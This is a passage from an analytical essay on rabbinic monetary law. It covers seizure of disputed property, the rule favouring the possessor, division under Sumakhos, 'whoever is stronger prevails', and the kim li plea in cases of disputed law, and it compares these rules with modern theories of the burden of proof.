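Shmuel's tenant became the possessor by living in the property until the end of the month. A person might also try to become the possessor by grabbing the disputed item, which the rabbis call seizure (*tefisa*).

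In Sefaria's *Bava Metzia.6a*, two men come to court gripping the same garment, and one snatches the whole of it in front of the judges. If the other man shouts, he has done all he can, and his opponent's greater strength doesn't affect who owns the garment. If he says nothing, he seems to be conceding. Rabbi Zeira asks whether he has conceded if he is silent at first, perhaps because he assumed the judges had seen everything, and shouts later. The rabbis leave the question open.

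In the next case, two men were arguing over a bathhouse that neither possessed, and one of them dedicated it to the Temple. The local rabbis stopped bathing there in case the dedication was valid. Rav Hamnuna thought the law of doubtful firstborn animals could settle the question.

Suppose a ewe has a male lamb and nobody knows whether she has given birth before. As with any doubtful firstborn, the owner keeps the lamb but may not shear it. In Sefaria's *Bava Metzia.6b*, Rav Hamnuna argues that if a priest grabbed the lamb, the court would not take it back, since the owner would then be the one without proof. He thought the owner couldn't shear the lamb in the meantime because the priest's power to seize it was enough to make it holy, even if the priest never did. By the same reasoning, a man with an unresolved claim to a bathhouse could dedicate it before he took possession.

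Rabba replied that the court might well take the lamb back from the priest. A firstborn is holy from birth without anyone dedicating it, so the ban on shearing doesn't show whether a priest may keep a lamb he seizes. Rav Chananya supported him with a rule that an owner includes certain doubtful animals in the pen when he sets aside a tenth of his new animals. He argued that if a priest could seize and keep such an animal, the owner would be using a priest's property to meet his own obligation.

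Abaye suggested that the owner might have had only nine other animals. If the doubtful one was his, he had ten and the tithe was valid, and if it was the priest's, he had nine and owed no tithe. But Abaye withdrew this suggestion, because only an animal that is certainly the tenth counts as a tithe.

Rav Acha of Difti then pointed out that a doubtful firstborn can't become a tithe, since it is already holy. In Sefaria's *Bava Metzia.7*, the rule about the pen therefore concerns the lambs used to redeem doubtful firstborn donkeys. This weakens Rav Chananya's proof considerably, because those lambs undoubtedly belonged to the owner beforehand. A court could take one back from a priest and still let the priest keep a doubtful firstborn.

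The rabbis return to the bathhouse case without ruling on whether the priest may keep the animal, and later authorities disagreed. Maimonides let him keep it, while the Rosh and Nachmanides made him return it. Karo followed Maimonides in the Shulchan Aruch, but Isserles added that the priest must return the animal even if the owner gave it to him in the mistaken belief that he had to. The Vilna Gaon, the leading Lithuanian scholar of the eighteenth century, noted that most authorities disagreed with Maimonides but still preferred his view.

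Some of Maimonides's defenders argue that Rabba only showed that the text *could* be read his way. Rashba had a more interesting defence, which Taragin also discusses in *Cases of Successful Tefisa*. He argued that nobody has ever certainly owned this lamb, because its ownership was in doubt from birth, and owning the ewe doesn't settle who owns the lamb. The judges therefore have no earlier owner to return it to and should not intervene.

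The other side replied that the owner was certain to have the right to choose which priest would get the lamb, and that this right makes him the possessor wherever the lamb is. Shabbatai Cohen (the Shakh), a seventeenth-century commentator who also wrote a book named after the priest's seizure, explained Isserles's ruling this way. The Rosh himself reasoned that seizure helps only a person who is certain of his claim, and the priest isn't. The Rosh cited Rav Nachman's ruling about the extra month, where the tenant had used the property without being sure that he was entitled to.

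### When a seizer may keep what he took

The Tosafists also required the seizer to claim with certainty that the thing is his. Abraham (2025) explains this condition by treating possession as a legal status rather than as evidence. A seizer who doesn't even claim that the thing is his can't acquire that status, while the original possessor had it before anyone sued and so keeps it even if he is unsure.

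Alternatively, the Tosafists would accept a seizure from before the doubt arose. If the doubt is about the law, it isn't obvious when it arose. According to Yeshivat Har Etzion's *Daf 6b*, the Shakh held that such a doubt already exists in the minds of the decisors, so nobody can seize property before it arises. *Kuntres ha-Sefekot*, a later book on doubtful claims, dates the doubt from when the particular court faces the question. On that view, a man who relies on a disputed legal opinion to seize property can still do so before the doubt arises.

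A seizer also has a stronger claim to count as the possessor if he got the thing lawfully. The Tosafists explained Shmuel's case of the tenant this way, since the tenant had moved in with the landlord's consent. One later authority limited this to things the other party had handed over for good, which excludes a deposit.

If nobody saw the seizure, the seizer has a *migo*, since he could have said that the thing was always his. The court therefore believes him when he admits taking it and says it was owed to him.

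Nachmanides rejected the Tosafists' conditions and allowed seizure in only two situations, described in Yeshivat Har Etzion's *Tefisa (II)* (2014). The first is a doubt that later evidence will probably resolve, as when a divorced woman claims the larger sum due to a bride who married as a virgin. Her husband is the possessor of the disputed 100 coins, but if she seizes them, the court leaves them with her because witnesses to the wedding may still come forward. The second is a deadlock between two pairs of witnesses, for example over whether the signatures on a bond are genuine.

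The same essay tries to explain both exceptions. A seizer benefits from the courts' reluctance to take property from its current holder, but his possession is no evidence of ownership, because everyone knows he seized the thing. Nachmanides lets him win only where the court has set aside the weak evidence of the original holder's possession, either because it expects better evidence or because conflicting testimony has cancelled out. This explanation works for a cloak but less well for the lamb, because having a lamb in your yard was never evidence of whether its mother had given birth before.

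Any rule that lets people keep what they seize encourages them to use force. The rabbis of the Talmud were aware of this danger. Rabbi Yochanan said that the oath for two men holding one garment was meant to stop people from seizing other people's clothes. It also seems pointless to leave the lamb with its owner for lack of proof if a priest with no better proof can then take it. According to an essay from Yeshivat Har Etzion, a court treats a person who takes a disputed thing from its possessor by force as a robber, even though it may be his.

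Defenders of seizure can say that the court only declines to undo a seizure when neither side can prove its case, and doesn't invite anyone to seize. But in several doubtful cases Maimonides writes that the claimant *should* seize, which sounds more like advice. In one, a master knocks out his slave's tooth and then blinds his eye. The slave goes free because of the tooth, but it is doubtful whether he can also claim damages for the eye, since he may not yet have been fully free when he lost it. If he seizes the amount, he keeps it, so seizure here helps the weaker man, who has no other way to collect.

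According to Yeshivat Har Etzion, the Tosafists answer that their conditions exclude anyone who behaves like a thief. A man who is sure of his claim, or who acts before there is a dispute, doesn't look like one. This deals with the priest, but the conditions also give someone who expects a lawsuit a reason to grab the property before the other side hears of the problem, and to do it when nobody is watching.

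## Other ways to treat doubtful money, and the case for the possessor

Judges can use the burden rule only if one party possesses the property. Sometimes both parties hold it, or neither does, or a third person is keeping it for them. The rabbis of the Talmud had other rules for these cases, and Sumakhos would have divided some doubtful money even when one party held it.

### Two men and a garment

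In the Mishnah that opens the tractate *Bava Metzia*, two men come to court holding the same garment, and each says that he found it and owns all of it. Each swears that he owns at least half, and they divide it. If one claims all of it and the other only half, the first gets three quarters and the second a quarter, because both agree that one half belongs to the first man and the judges divide only the half in dispute.

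The Tosafists asked whether the second man deserved more. If he had lied and claimed the whole garment, he would have got half, so it seems the judges should believe him when he claims only half. This is a *migo*, like the one that helped Rabban Gamliel's bride. One answer in their glosses is that a *migo* can't take property from its possessor, and the first man apparently counts as possessing the whole garment too.

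Yeshivat Har Etzion's *Shenayim Ochazin Be-Tallit* gives two explanations of why the men divide the garment. One is that each man possesses half, so the judges are only applying the burden rule to each half. The other is that the two grips cancel out, leaving no possessor, so the judges impose a compromise. The first explanation fits the Talmud's rule that a man who firmly holds part of the cloth keeps that part and divides only the rest. But Rashi and Maimonides also divided property that neither party was holding, as long as both might be telling the truth, which fits the second explanation better.

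### Sumakhos and his limits

Sumakhos divided the value of the dead calf in the goring case, although the ox's owner held the money. The rabbis also attributed to him the division of the calf born around the time its mother was swapped for a donkey. In the discussion that Hadran translates, Rava held that Sumakhos divided property only when neither party knew the truth, and he reworded the Mishnah's account of this case so that each man says "perhaps". But Rabba bar Rav Huna thought Sumakhos would divide the calf even if both men were certain.

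The same Mishnah discusses a man who owned two fields, a big one worth, say, 200 and a small one worth 100, and sold one of them. If neither he nor the buyer knows which field he sold, they divide the difference of 100. If the buyer is sure it was the big one and the seller is sure it was the small one, the seller swears and hands over the small one. This ruling is a difficulty for Rabba bar Rav Huna, because both men are certain but they don't divide. The rabbis answered that Sumakhos did not require division where Torah law required an oath. They then had trouble explaining why Torah law would require one here, since people don't normally swear about land.

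The Tosafists limited Sumakhos's rule to doubts that exist apart from anything the parties say, because otherwise a stranger could get half of any cloak just by claiming it. Judges who knew only that someone had swapped a cow, and that she had calved at about that time, would already be unsure who owned the calf. But when a stranger claims the cloak Simeon is wearing, the claim is the only reason to doubt that it is Simeon's. Yeshivat Har Etzion's *Daf 2b* explains that one of the two men must be lying about the cloak, and the judges merely don't know which, whereas the calf's situation itself leaves both possibilities open.

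The Talmud's term for the condition is *derara de-mamona*, roughly a financial connection. Another commentary in the Shalom Hartman Institute's collection takes it to mean that a mistake in either direction would cost somebody money he already had, rather than just deprive him of a gain. The Tosafists also quote a Rabbi Shmuel, who narrowed Sumakhos's rule further. In his view, even Sumakhos left property with a possessor who was certain it was his, and divided it only if nobody held it or the holder wasn't sure.

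### A boat, two deeds and a deposit

Two men were fighting over a boat that neither possessed. One asked the court to impound it while he looked for witnesses. In Hadran's *Bava Batra 34*, Rav Huna says the judges should do so and Rav Yehuda says they shouldn't. The man found no witnesses and asked the judges to release the boat so that whoever was stronger could take it. The Talmud concludes that a court should not impound property in such a dispute, but that if it has, it should not release it.

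Rav Nachman ruled that "whoever is stronger prevails" (*kol de-alim gevar*) when two men each said that a property had belonged to his ancestors and neither had any evidence. The Rashbam, a twelfth-century French commentator, explained that the judges stay out of the dispute because witnesses might still turn up and force them to reverse their ruling.

The Rosh added that the true owner will probably fight harder, because he knows the thing is his, while his opponent has to worry about losing it again once the proof arrives. This seems optimistic, and the Rosh didn't rely on it consistently. All Daf's *The Logic of "Kol d'Alim Gevar"* points out that a second fight should be as good a test as the first, yet the Rosh forbade the loser to try again. In one of his letters he also described the rule as a withdrawal by the court. All Daf suggests that he was really trying to explain how judges,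 who are supposed to keep the peace, could permit a fight.

The Tosafists let the loser take the thing back if he could. Tablet notes that neither man can then ever feel secure, so both have a good reason to settle. Commentators also disagreed about what kind of strength counted. According to Yeshivat Har Etzion's *Kol De-alim Gavar*, the Rashbam allowed physical force, but the Rosh wanted the parties to compete only with arguments and with evidence too weak for a court.

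The same essay describes a dispute between neighbours over water in which the doubt was about the law. Rav and Shmuel disagreed about which neighbour had the right to the water, and the rabbis could not decide between the two opinions, so they let the stronger neighbour prevail. The Rosh's theory doesn't work here, because neither neighbour has private knowledge that would make him fight harder.

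One reason not to divide the boat is that nobody is holding it. The Tosafists report another reason, which is that one of the men must be lying, and a court that divided the boat would be helping the liar. In the case of the garment, both may be honest, because two people can grab a garment at the same moment and each believe that he was first.

In another case, two people have deeds to the same field, both with the same date. Rav divided the field between them, while Shmuel left it to the discretion of the judges (*shuda de-dayyanei*), who could award it to either. In Sefaria's *Bava Batra 35a*, the rabbis ask why the stronger shouldn't prevail here too. They answer that no one will ever learn the truth about the deeds, so the judges may as well decide now.

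Judges can also leave doubtful money where it is until the truth is known. Suppose two men left money with a third, one of them 100 and the other 200, and each says that the 200 was his. Each gets 100, and the third man keeps the remaining 100 "until Elijah comes", meaning until the prophet returns and settles the question. My Jewish Learning's *Bava Metzia 3* quotes Rabbi Yosei's objection, "what did the swindler lose?" The liar gets his own 100 back either way, so he loses nothing by lying. Rabbi Yosei would have held back all 300, which gives the liar a reason to confess but also withholds the honest man's 200.

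Joseph ibn Migash, a Spanish authority of the early twelfth century, combined these rulings in a passage translated by the Shalom Hartman Institute. In his scheme, a sole possessor keeps the thing, and a court turns to the other rules only when there is no sole possessor. Joint holders swear and divide it, and a third party who has it keeps it until Elijah comes. If nobody has it but witnesses might still come forward, the stronger prevails. If witnesses can't settle the matter, the parties divide the thing when each has a financial connection to it, and otherwise the judges use their discretion.

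### How much money each rule misplaces

Suppose Simeon holds 100 coins and the judges, after hearing all the evidence, think Reuben's claim to them is 70 per cent likely to be right. If they always leave the money with the possessor in such cases, they will be wrong 70 times in 100, so an average of 70 coins will end up with the wrong man. If they divide the money equally, 50 coins will end up with the wrong man every time. If they give it all to the likelier owner, they will be wrong 30 times in 100, and the average will be 30 coins. The table gives the same calculation for weaker claims. At 50 per cent, neither man is likelier to be the owner, and giving all the money to either one leaves an average of 50 coins with the wrong man.

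| Chance that the claim is right | Leave it with the possessor | Divide it equally | Give it to the likelier owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70 | 50 | 30 |
| 50% | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 30% | 30 | 50 | 30 |
| Most that can go wrong in one case | 100 | 50 | 100 |

The burden rule therefore doesn't minimise average error. It does as well as any of these rules when the claimant's chance of being right is 50 per cent or less, and gets steadily worse above that. Because Shmuel doesn't follow majorities in money cases, the rule still applies where its average error is highest.

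The average result is no reason to prefer division either. It is always midway between the results of leaving the money with the possessor and giving it to the claimant, so one of those is at least as good. The advantage of division is that nobody loses more than 50 coins, which matters a lot to a litigant who could survive losing 50 but not 100.

The burden rule looks better if most unproven claims are weak. Suppose a court hears ten claims that are 30 per cent likely to be true for every one that is 70 per cent likely, each for 100 coins. Over eleven such claims, the burden rule leaves an average of 370 coins with the wrong person, while dividing the money misplaces 550. Giving each sum to the likelier owner misplaces 330, only slightly fewer than the burden rule, and requires judges to estimate the odds in every case. If the proportions are reversed, the burden rule misplaces 730 coins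 and the likelier-owner rule still misplaces only 330.

In these sums, a coin wrongly taken from Simeon counts as no worse than a coin wrongly left with him. But the rabbis considered some mistakes worse than others. Halbertal (2020), in *The Birth of Doubt*, argues that the certainty they required in each area of law depended on how bad an error would be. When a wall collapses on the Sabbath, people may clear the rubble even if it is doubtful that anyone is alive under it, because leaving someone to die is so much worse than breaking the Sabbath for nothing.

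By the same reasoning, judges who leave the money with Simeon when the claimant is 70 per cent likely to be right are acting as if taking it wrongly were at least two and a third times as bad as leaving it wrongly (70 divided by 30). At 90 per cent, it would have to be at least nine times as bad.

Some modern lawyers would award a share of the claim that matches its probability. If the claim is 70 per cent likely, Reuben would get 70 coins, and the average error would be 42. Giving everything to the likelier owner produces a smaller average error, but Pelled (2021), in *All-or-Nothing, or Something*, shows how proportional awards can lead people to behave better. In his example, a doctor negligently misses a cancer in a patient who had a 30 per cent chance of surviving if diagnosed promptly. If patients must show that the negligence probably caused the death, the doctor never pays, however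 often this happens. If the chance had been 70 per cent, the doctor would pay for every death, including those that a prompt diagnosis would not have prevented. If the doctor instead pays 30 or 70 per cent of the damages each time, the total matches the harm done.

Pelled recommends this when the parties know as little as the court, and in some cases when only one of them knows the truth. If both know what happened, he prefers that the winner take everything, on the assumption that a true story is easier to prove than an invented one. He also thinks that if the purpose of private law is to put right a wrong between two people, the winner should take everything even when nobody knows the truth. Rava's version of Sumakhos is nearly the same, since he divides the calf only if both men say "perhaps". The Tosafists' test is a little different, because a doubt can exist apart from the parties'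 claims even if one of them was in the field when the cow calved. Sumakhos gives each side half whatever the odds, so under his rule Pelled's doctor would pay too much in the first example and too little in the second.

### Reasons to favour the possessor

A midrash, an early rabbinic commentary on scripture, illustrates the rule with a man who is wearing his cloak, ploughing with his cow or sitting in his house when another man comes along and says, "It's mine." Abraham, in *A Look at My Method of Study and at First-Order Halakhic Ruling*, gives a practical reason for making the second man prove it. Otherwise any liar could stop anyone in the street and claim his property, and a few such liars would put everyone at risk. Abraham adds that the possessor poses no such danger, because he gains nothing by inventing a claim to what he already has.

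This is a good argument against dividing property whenever someone asks for it. It is a much weaker argument against giving the money to the likelier owner, because a stranger's bare word doesn't make his claim to a cloak 70 per cent likely. When the dispute is about a debt, either side may lie, since a dishonest borrower can deny that he borrowed anything. The rabbis thought that borrowers were growing bolder about this.

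Economists have tried to weigh the two dangers together. Louis Kaplow's *Burden of Proof* (2012) starts from how people behave before any lawsuit. If claimants need very strong evidence, people who do harm often get away with it and have less reason to be careful. If claimants need very little evidence, people avoid useful activities for fear of wrongly having to pay, as when doctors turn away high-risk patients. With loans, a strict rule makes lenders cautious and a loose one makes borrowers cautious, though a lender can protect himself by insisting on a written bond.

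Kaplow thinks that the right threshold depends on how large these effects are, and that lawyers have rarely tried to find out. He suspects that common-law courts settled on "more likely than not" in civil cases largely because 50 per cent is a conspicuous number. He points out that nobody would use one fixed probability to decide on every kind of surgery. His criticism applies at least as strongly to a rule that favours the possessor at almost any probability.

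His approach does help the rule in one respect, because a rule can award more money to the wrong party than necessary and still have good effects on behaviour. *Deterrence vs Judicial Error* argues similarly that the common-law standard doesn't minimise expected error but may give people the best incentives. Whether the rabbinic rule gives the best incentives is an empirical question. It probably encourages people to write bonds and call witnesses, but it also rewards debtors whose creditors trusted them.

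Another defence is that protecting possession keeps the peace. This is a reason to have a definite rule, since without one the parties may fight, as in the case of the boat, where even the Rosh did not let them fight again once one had won. But a judgment for Reuben would end the quarrel just as well as a judgment for Simeon. Leaving the money where it is has only the small extra advantage that nobody has to collect it.

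Abraham puts more weight on the idea that a court needs a reason before it acts, which is how he reads Rav Ashi's remark about the patient and the doctor. Rabbenu Chananel, an eleventh-century North African commentator, similarly held that judges have no right to take something from a person when they don't know who owns it. This argument works well for the calf, where the judges have no evidence either way. But if the claimant is 70 per cent likely to be right, they do have a reason to act, though an imperfect one, and the argument doesn't explain why they should ignore it.

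It is also doubtful that the court does nothing when it leaves the money with Simeon. In the boat case the judges do stay out of it, and whoever is stronger gets the boat. But if Reuben tries to take the coins by force, the court will treat him as a robber, so it is protecting Simeon.

The remaining argument is that wrongly taking money from the possessor is worse than wrongly leaving it with him. Common-law writers mostly deny this for civil cases. Kaplow quotes a leading American treatise on evidence, according to which a mistaken judgment for the plaintiff "is no worse than" one for the defendant. The Israeli scholar Michal Tikochinsky, quoted by the Shalom Hartman Institute, describes two views of ownership that lead to different answers. In the first, the possessor has an absolute right that only conclusive proof can overcome. In the second, a claim with a reasonable basis is itself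 a kind of ownership, which competes with the possessor's. Under the second view, judges who wrongly dismiss Reuben's claim have deprived him of something that was his.

People plan around what they already hold, so losing 100 coins may hurt more than failing to receive them. This is a fair reason to favour a farmer over a priest who would be getting a gift. It is less convincing when Reuben lent the coins last year and planned on having them back. The judge's own responsibility also matters, because he causes the loss if he takes the coins and only fails to correct it if he leaves them. Perhaps this justifies requiring somewhat more than a bare majority, but it would have to be a very strong consideration to justify leaving Simeon the money when Reuben is 90 per cent likely to be right.

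In *How to Live Communally Amidst Doubts*, a review of Halbertal's book, Berman (2021) describes the rabbis' choice between division and possession as often far from ideal, and as reflecting a preference for arbitration that was fair or at least good enough.

### Protecting those who already have the money

The main objection to the burden rule is that it favours whoever already has the wealth. Suppose a landlord withholds a deposit of 100 coins from each of fifty tenants, and each tenant has an unproven claim that is 70 per cent likely to be right. The landlord keeps all 5,000 coins, although on average 3,500 of them belong to the tenants. He benefits from every mistake in favour of the possessor, whereas in unconnected lawsuits the benefit of such mistakes may at least be spread among many people.

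Eliezer Rivlin, a former deputy president of Israel's Supreme Court, tried to address a similar problem in the ordinary civil standard of proof. *The Problem of Uncertain Factual Causation in Israeli Tort Law* explains that he would depart from that standard when a wrongdoer exposes a group of victims to the same recurring risk and the standard consistently favours one side. His colleagues disagreed about how far to go. According to Versa's summary of *Carmel Haifa Hospital v. Malul*, Justice Procaccia said that only legislation should change the standard. Justice Naor thought that Rivlin's conditions suited cases in which nobody knows which people the wrongdoer harmed, whereas this case was about whether the defendant had caused the harm at all.

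Defenders of the burden rule can reply that the possessor is often the poorer party. A borrower possesses the money he owes, so the rule protects him from his lender, and it protects a poor man's cloak from a rich neighbour who claims it. Dividing doubtful money could easily be worse for the poor. If claimants received half of whatever they claimed without proof, people with the time and money to bring many lawsuits would profit.

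The rabbis also made an exception where the objection is especially strong, letting hired workers collect their wages by swearing an oath. The tenants have no such exception and would have to prove their claims with receipts or witnesses.

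## From doubtful facts to disputed law: the kim li plea

In the cases of the dead calf and the doubtful firstborn, the judges did not know all the facts. In the case of the 1,000 coins, only the law is in doubt, so Simeon needs the burden rule to cover legal doubt as well.

It isn't obvious that the rule for doubtful facts should also apply to disputed law. A lender can prepare for a dispute about facts by asking for a bond or lending in front of witnesses, but no bond would have protected Reuben from a legal opinion he had never heard of. Judges are also supposed to know the law, but not facts such as when a cow calved. Simeon's answer is that he stands to lose his coins whether the judges are unsure about the facts or the law. If a court needs a good reason to take them, the possibility that he owes them is a poor one in either case.

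Samuel de Medina, a leading rabbi in sixteenth-century Salonica, gave a version of this argument in a responsum (a written answer to a legal question) that Amihai Radzyner quotes in *The Kim Li Plea in Compelling a Divorce* (2022). When the opposing opinions of great authorities are evenly or almost evenly balanced, the law itself is in doubt. The claimant has the burden of proof but can't meet it, because nobody in the present generation can decide between the authorities, so the money stays where it is. De Medina added that rabbis had come to allow the plea even when a majority supported the claimant.

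The argument depends heavily on the idea that nobody can decide. Somebody might have been in the field when the cow calved, so her owner at least had a chance of finding a witness, but Reuben has to prove something that de Medina thinks no living person can prove.

### A forged deed

The source for treating disputed law this way is a pair of lawsuits in the *Babylonian Talmud* (Bava Batra 32b). In the first, a man finds someone else on his land and asks what he is doing there. The occupier says that he bought the land from him and produces a deed, which the owner calls a forgery. The occupier then leans over to the judge, Rabbah, and whispers that the deed is forged, but that he had a proper one, lost it, and thought it best to come to court with some sort of document.

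Rabbah believed him. A liar would have insisted that the deed was genuine, so the occupier had no reason to invent the story about losing one. This is a *migo*, the kind of argument that helped Rabban Gamliel's bride. Rav Yosef objected that Rabbah was relying on the document, which was "only a piece of clay".

In the second lawsuit, a man demands repayment of a debt of 100 zuz (silver coins) and produces a bond. When the defendant calls it forged, the claimant whispers the same confession to Rabbah. Rabbah believes him too, and Rav Yosef makes the same objection.

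A later rabbi, Rav Idi bar Avin, ruled that the law follows Rabbah about the land and Rav Yosef about the money, so the occupier kept the land and the man being sued kept his 100 zuz. Rav Idi gave the same reason both times, which was that the property should stay where it was. Without that reason the rulings would look inconsistent, because an argument good enough to win the land should also win the debt. The Rashbam, as the Steinsaltz Center reports in *Bava Batra 32a-b* (2017), thought Rav Idi was unsure which of the two rabbis was right and so left things as they were.

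Rav Idi may not have been in doubt about the law. The Tosafists held elsewhere that a *migo* can't take property from its possessor, and he may have thought that it could still protect a possessor. If so, his ruling is no guide for a court that is in doubt. His words fit the Rashbam's reading better, since he spoke only of where the property was and not of how good the argument was, but they don't rule out the other reading.

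Because the dispute was over land, the Tosafists also had to explain why the prior owner lost. The prior owner of land normally prevails over the occupier, and this occupier had admitted buying from the man who was suing him. The Tosafists answered that prior ownership can decide a deadlock between two pairs of witnesses, but not a doubt about which rabbi to follow.

A commentator on Maimonides's code, whose note is on Sefaria, objected that the doubt here was about a fact, whether the owner had sold the field, and not about the law. Rabbah and Rav Yosef disagreed only about whether a weak *migo* was evidence that he had. The commentator answers that when two witnesses contradict two others, the judges know the evidence is evenly balanced, but they don't know this when Rabbah and Rav Yosef disagree. Rabbah may be right, in which case the occupier has very strong proof, so the judges shouldn't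 move him off the land.

This explains well why the occupier won, but it also makes his case less like Simeon's. Rav Idi's two cases involved a doubtful sale and a doubtful loan, plus a dispute about what counts as evidence of them, whereas no fact is missing in Simeon's case.

Rav Idi's ruling soon served as a precedent. A guarantor had paid a lender 100 zuz for a borrower, whose bond he now held, and wanted the money back. The borrower said he had already repaid the guarantor, who replied that the borrower had then borrowed the money again. Rav Idi sent to ask Abaye what to do, and Abaye reminded him of his own ruling that the money stays where it is. Once the borrower had repaid, the bond was worth no more than a forged one. But if the guarantor said he had returned the coins because they were worn or rusty, the bond would still be good, because the borrower had never really paid off the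 original debt.

### The Rosh's rule for judges who cannot decide

In his work on the tractate Sanhedrin (4:6), the Rosh made a general rule out of Rav Idi's ruling. Gad Machta quotes the passage in *Kim Li*, a study of the plea. The Rosh writes that if two great authorities disagree and the judge can't decide between them, he must not take money on the basis of a doubt. He cites the cases of the land and the money in Bava Batra 32b, and concludes that in every doubt of law the court leaves property with its possessor.

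The Rosh applied this rule beyond the two lawsuits about forged documents. In one responsum, he used it for a purely legal question on which earlier authorities had disagreed: whether a gift from a girl who is still a minor is valid. He wrote in the name of his teacher, Meir of Rothenburg, that because of the disagreement a court does not take money from its possessor, and he again cited Bava Batra 32b. Jonathan Eybeschütz, who wrote the *Tumim*, an eighteenth-century commentary on the monetary section of the Shulchan Aruch, thought the Rosh had cited both the Talmud and his teacher to keep judges from simply doing as they pleased.

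But the rule applies only when the judge can't decide. In Karo's summary of the same passage, a court may take money despite a dispute among the authorities if the judge settles the question with proof. So Simeon can rely on the split among the authorities only if the judges can't resolve it.

By the sixteenth century the standard code included the wider rule. According to Yeshiva.co, Isserles applied the burden of proof to disputes among decisors as well as to doubts about the facts.

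The plea has generally applied only in monetary cases. Radzyner quotes an argument for this limit from Jacob Reischer, an eighteenth-century authority on Jewish law. If people could plead kim li about ritual prohibitions, no one could ever have been convicted as a rebellious elder, because anyone on trial for defying the high court would have said that he held the other opinion.

### Joseph Colon and the great mountains

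The Rosh was instructing judges, whereas the kim li plea is made by a defendant. Machta finds the expression used in this sense by the end of the Middle Ages, and cites the responsa of Joseph Colon (the Maharik), an Italian authority who lived from about 1410 to 1480. Sefaria's *Joseph Colon (Maharik)* notes that Isserles often quoted him.

Colon was discussing a question on which Rashi disagreed with his grandson Rabbenu Tam, the leading Tosafist of his day. A Rabbi Samuel apparently held that someone who had seized property relying on Rashi's view could keep it, and Colon tried to work out why.

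Someone who seizes property is normally supposed to be certain of his claim. Colon argued that nobody could claim to be certain that the law follows Rashi and not Rabbenu Tam, since plainly no one alive was able to decide between them. He considered his own generation "orphans of orphans" compared with Meir of Rothenburg, and even Meir, well over a century earlier, had been in doubt when authorities of that rank disagreed and had left the burden of proof on the claimant.

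Colon still thought the seizure could stand. A priest who seizes a doubtful firstborn has no plea at all, while the seizer here can at least say that his own reasoning agrees with Rashi's. Colon admitted that this plea was weak, but he thought it was enough when combined with seizure.

Machta cites this responsum as number 161 in his discussion but as 165 under the quotation, so the right number is uncertain. Responsum 149, a different text that also comes up in discussions of the plea, concerns whether a husband had to return his wife's dowry to her father when she had married as a minor and then died. Colon said there that a litigant can't plead kim li based on a lone opinion.

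### What Simeon is claiming

Taken literally, "I hold as Rashi does" is a statement of opinion, and Menachem Elon, a historian of Jewish law and a judge on Israel's Supreme Court, defined the plea that way. In his definition, which Radzyner quotes, the defendant may say he believes the opinion favouring him is correct, and the court leaves the money with him until someone proves that opinion wrong.

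The kim li plea sounds like a certain claim, and Colon gave it the same effect as one when he let the seizer keep what he had taken. Joseph ibn Lev, a sixteenth-century Ottoman rabbi, classed it as an uncertain claim, which can't help a seizer. Hayyim Benveniste, who compiled a large digest of later rulings in the seventeenth century, wondered whether Colon considered the plea a certain claim or only similar to one.

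Ibn Lev seems right about what Simeon can know. Simeon may be certain that he never borrowed 100 coins, because he would have been there, but he can't have the same kind of certainty that Rashi read a passage of the Talmud correctly when great scholars disagreed with him. Colon also said that nobody could be certain of that, so he and ibn Lev disagreed less about Simeon's knowledge than about how certain a seizer must be.

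If Simeon has held the coins all along, it makes no difference whether Ibn Lev or Colon is right. Rav Nachman's rule protects a possessor who is unsure of the facts, so it should also protect one who is unsure about the law. But if Simeon took the coins from Reuben last week, Ibn Lev would make him return them, while Colon would let him keep them.

Alternatively, Simeon may just be reminding the judges that they are in doubt, without claiming anything about the law himself. The judges then don't need to ask whether he sincerely agrees with Rashi or has read his commentary. This interpretation fits the Rosh best, since his rule depends on the judge's doubt and doesn't mention the defendant's opinion.

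### Who has to raise the plea

If kim li is only a reminder, Simeon shouldn't need to say it. According to Machta, most authorities agree that the judges raise it for him. Refael Yitzhak Mayo reported that all the courts had come to apply the plea for possessors who never mentioned it. Yitzhak Abulafia reasoned that a possessor may not know that any decisor supports him, because not everyone has studied the law, and that judges who do know can't keep silent and take his money. Machta concludes that the usual phrase, "pleading for the litigant", is loose, because the judges are doing their own job of finding out whether the law is settled.

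Ovadia Yosef, a Sephardi chief rabbi of Israel, considered whether judges should raise the plea for a litigant who doesn't raise it himself. He was discussing a case where a man denied that he was the father of his partner's son, and some decisors' views would have helped the man. Yosef held that courts do raise the plea themselves. He also warned judges to search the later literature thoroughly for support for the possessor that they might have missed. Some authorities go further and say that a judgment is void if it wrongly ordered a payment.

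This arrangement favors Simeon. The judges do the research, so he can benefit from opinions he has never heard of. Reuben gets no comparable help, because an overlooked decisor who supports him doesn't remove the doubt.

Other authorities require the litigant to raise the plea himself, unless he is an orphan. Benveniste says in one place that courts plead kim li only for orphans and for people whose creditors collect in their absence, but elsewhere he seems to have courts plead it for everyone. Mayo suggested, while admitting that the reading was forced, that the second passage is about a man who asks the judges to find him any argument that works, without naming kim li.

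Jacob Castro, a sixteenth-century Egyptian rabbi known as Mahariksh, had a more principled reason for making the litigant speak. In his view, a defendant who pleads kim li decides his own case according to the minority opinion, and the judges treat it as already decided. The plea therefore doesn't come from doubt about the law. Castro compared this to the Talmud's saying that Rabbi Eliezer is good enough to rely on in an emergency.

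Machta asks what difference Simeon's words can make, since the judges already know about the minority opinion. He suggests that Castro was thinking about the ban on theft. On this reading, if Simeon says that the money is his and has an opinion he can rely on in an emergency, he may keep it, and the court leaves him alone because he has that right. For the Rosh, however, Simeon keeps the money because the court doesn't know what to do.

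Castro's version has a parallel in probabilism, a doctrine in Catholic moral theology. Its defenders held that a person in doubt may act on a respectable opinion even if the opposite opinion is more likely to be right. Hanina Ben-Menahem's *Doubt, choice and conviction* (2003) compares the kim li plea with this doctrine.

If the plea is Simeon's own decision, it's fair to ask whether he is competent to make it. David Friedman of Karlin, an eastern European rabbi of the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, allowed the plea only to a litigant who was a serious scholar and had his own arguments to strengthen the rejected opinion. Any other litigant needed more judges to agree with him than to disagree.

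Friedman's condition would stop most people from choosing whichever authority suits them. Solomon Luria complained about this practice in the sixteenth century. He wrote that litigants plead kim li and each picks his own authority, Sephardim following Sephardim and French Jews following the French, as if the Torah were an inheritance for families. Elon thought the plea undermined reasonable and orderly judging, though Radzyner notes that Ben-Menahem disagreed.

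But the condition would also be unfair to ordinary defendants. Two men with the same facts, supported by the same decisors, would get different judgments because one had studied longer in a yeshiva. Yosef rejected the condition because other authorities make no such distinction. Abulafia's reasoning would lead to nearly the opposite rule, since he thought the unlearned possessor most needed the court's help.

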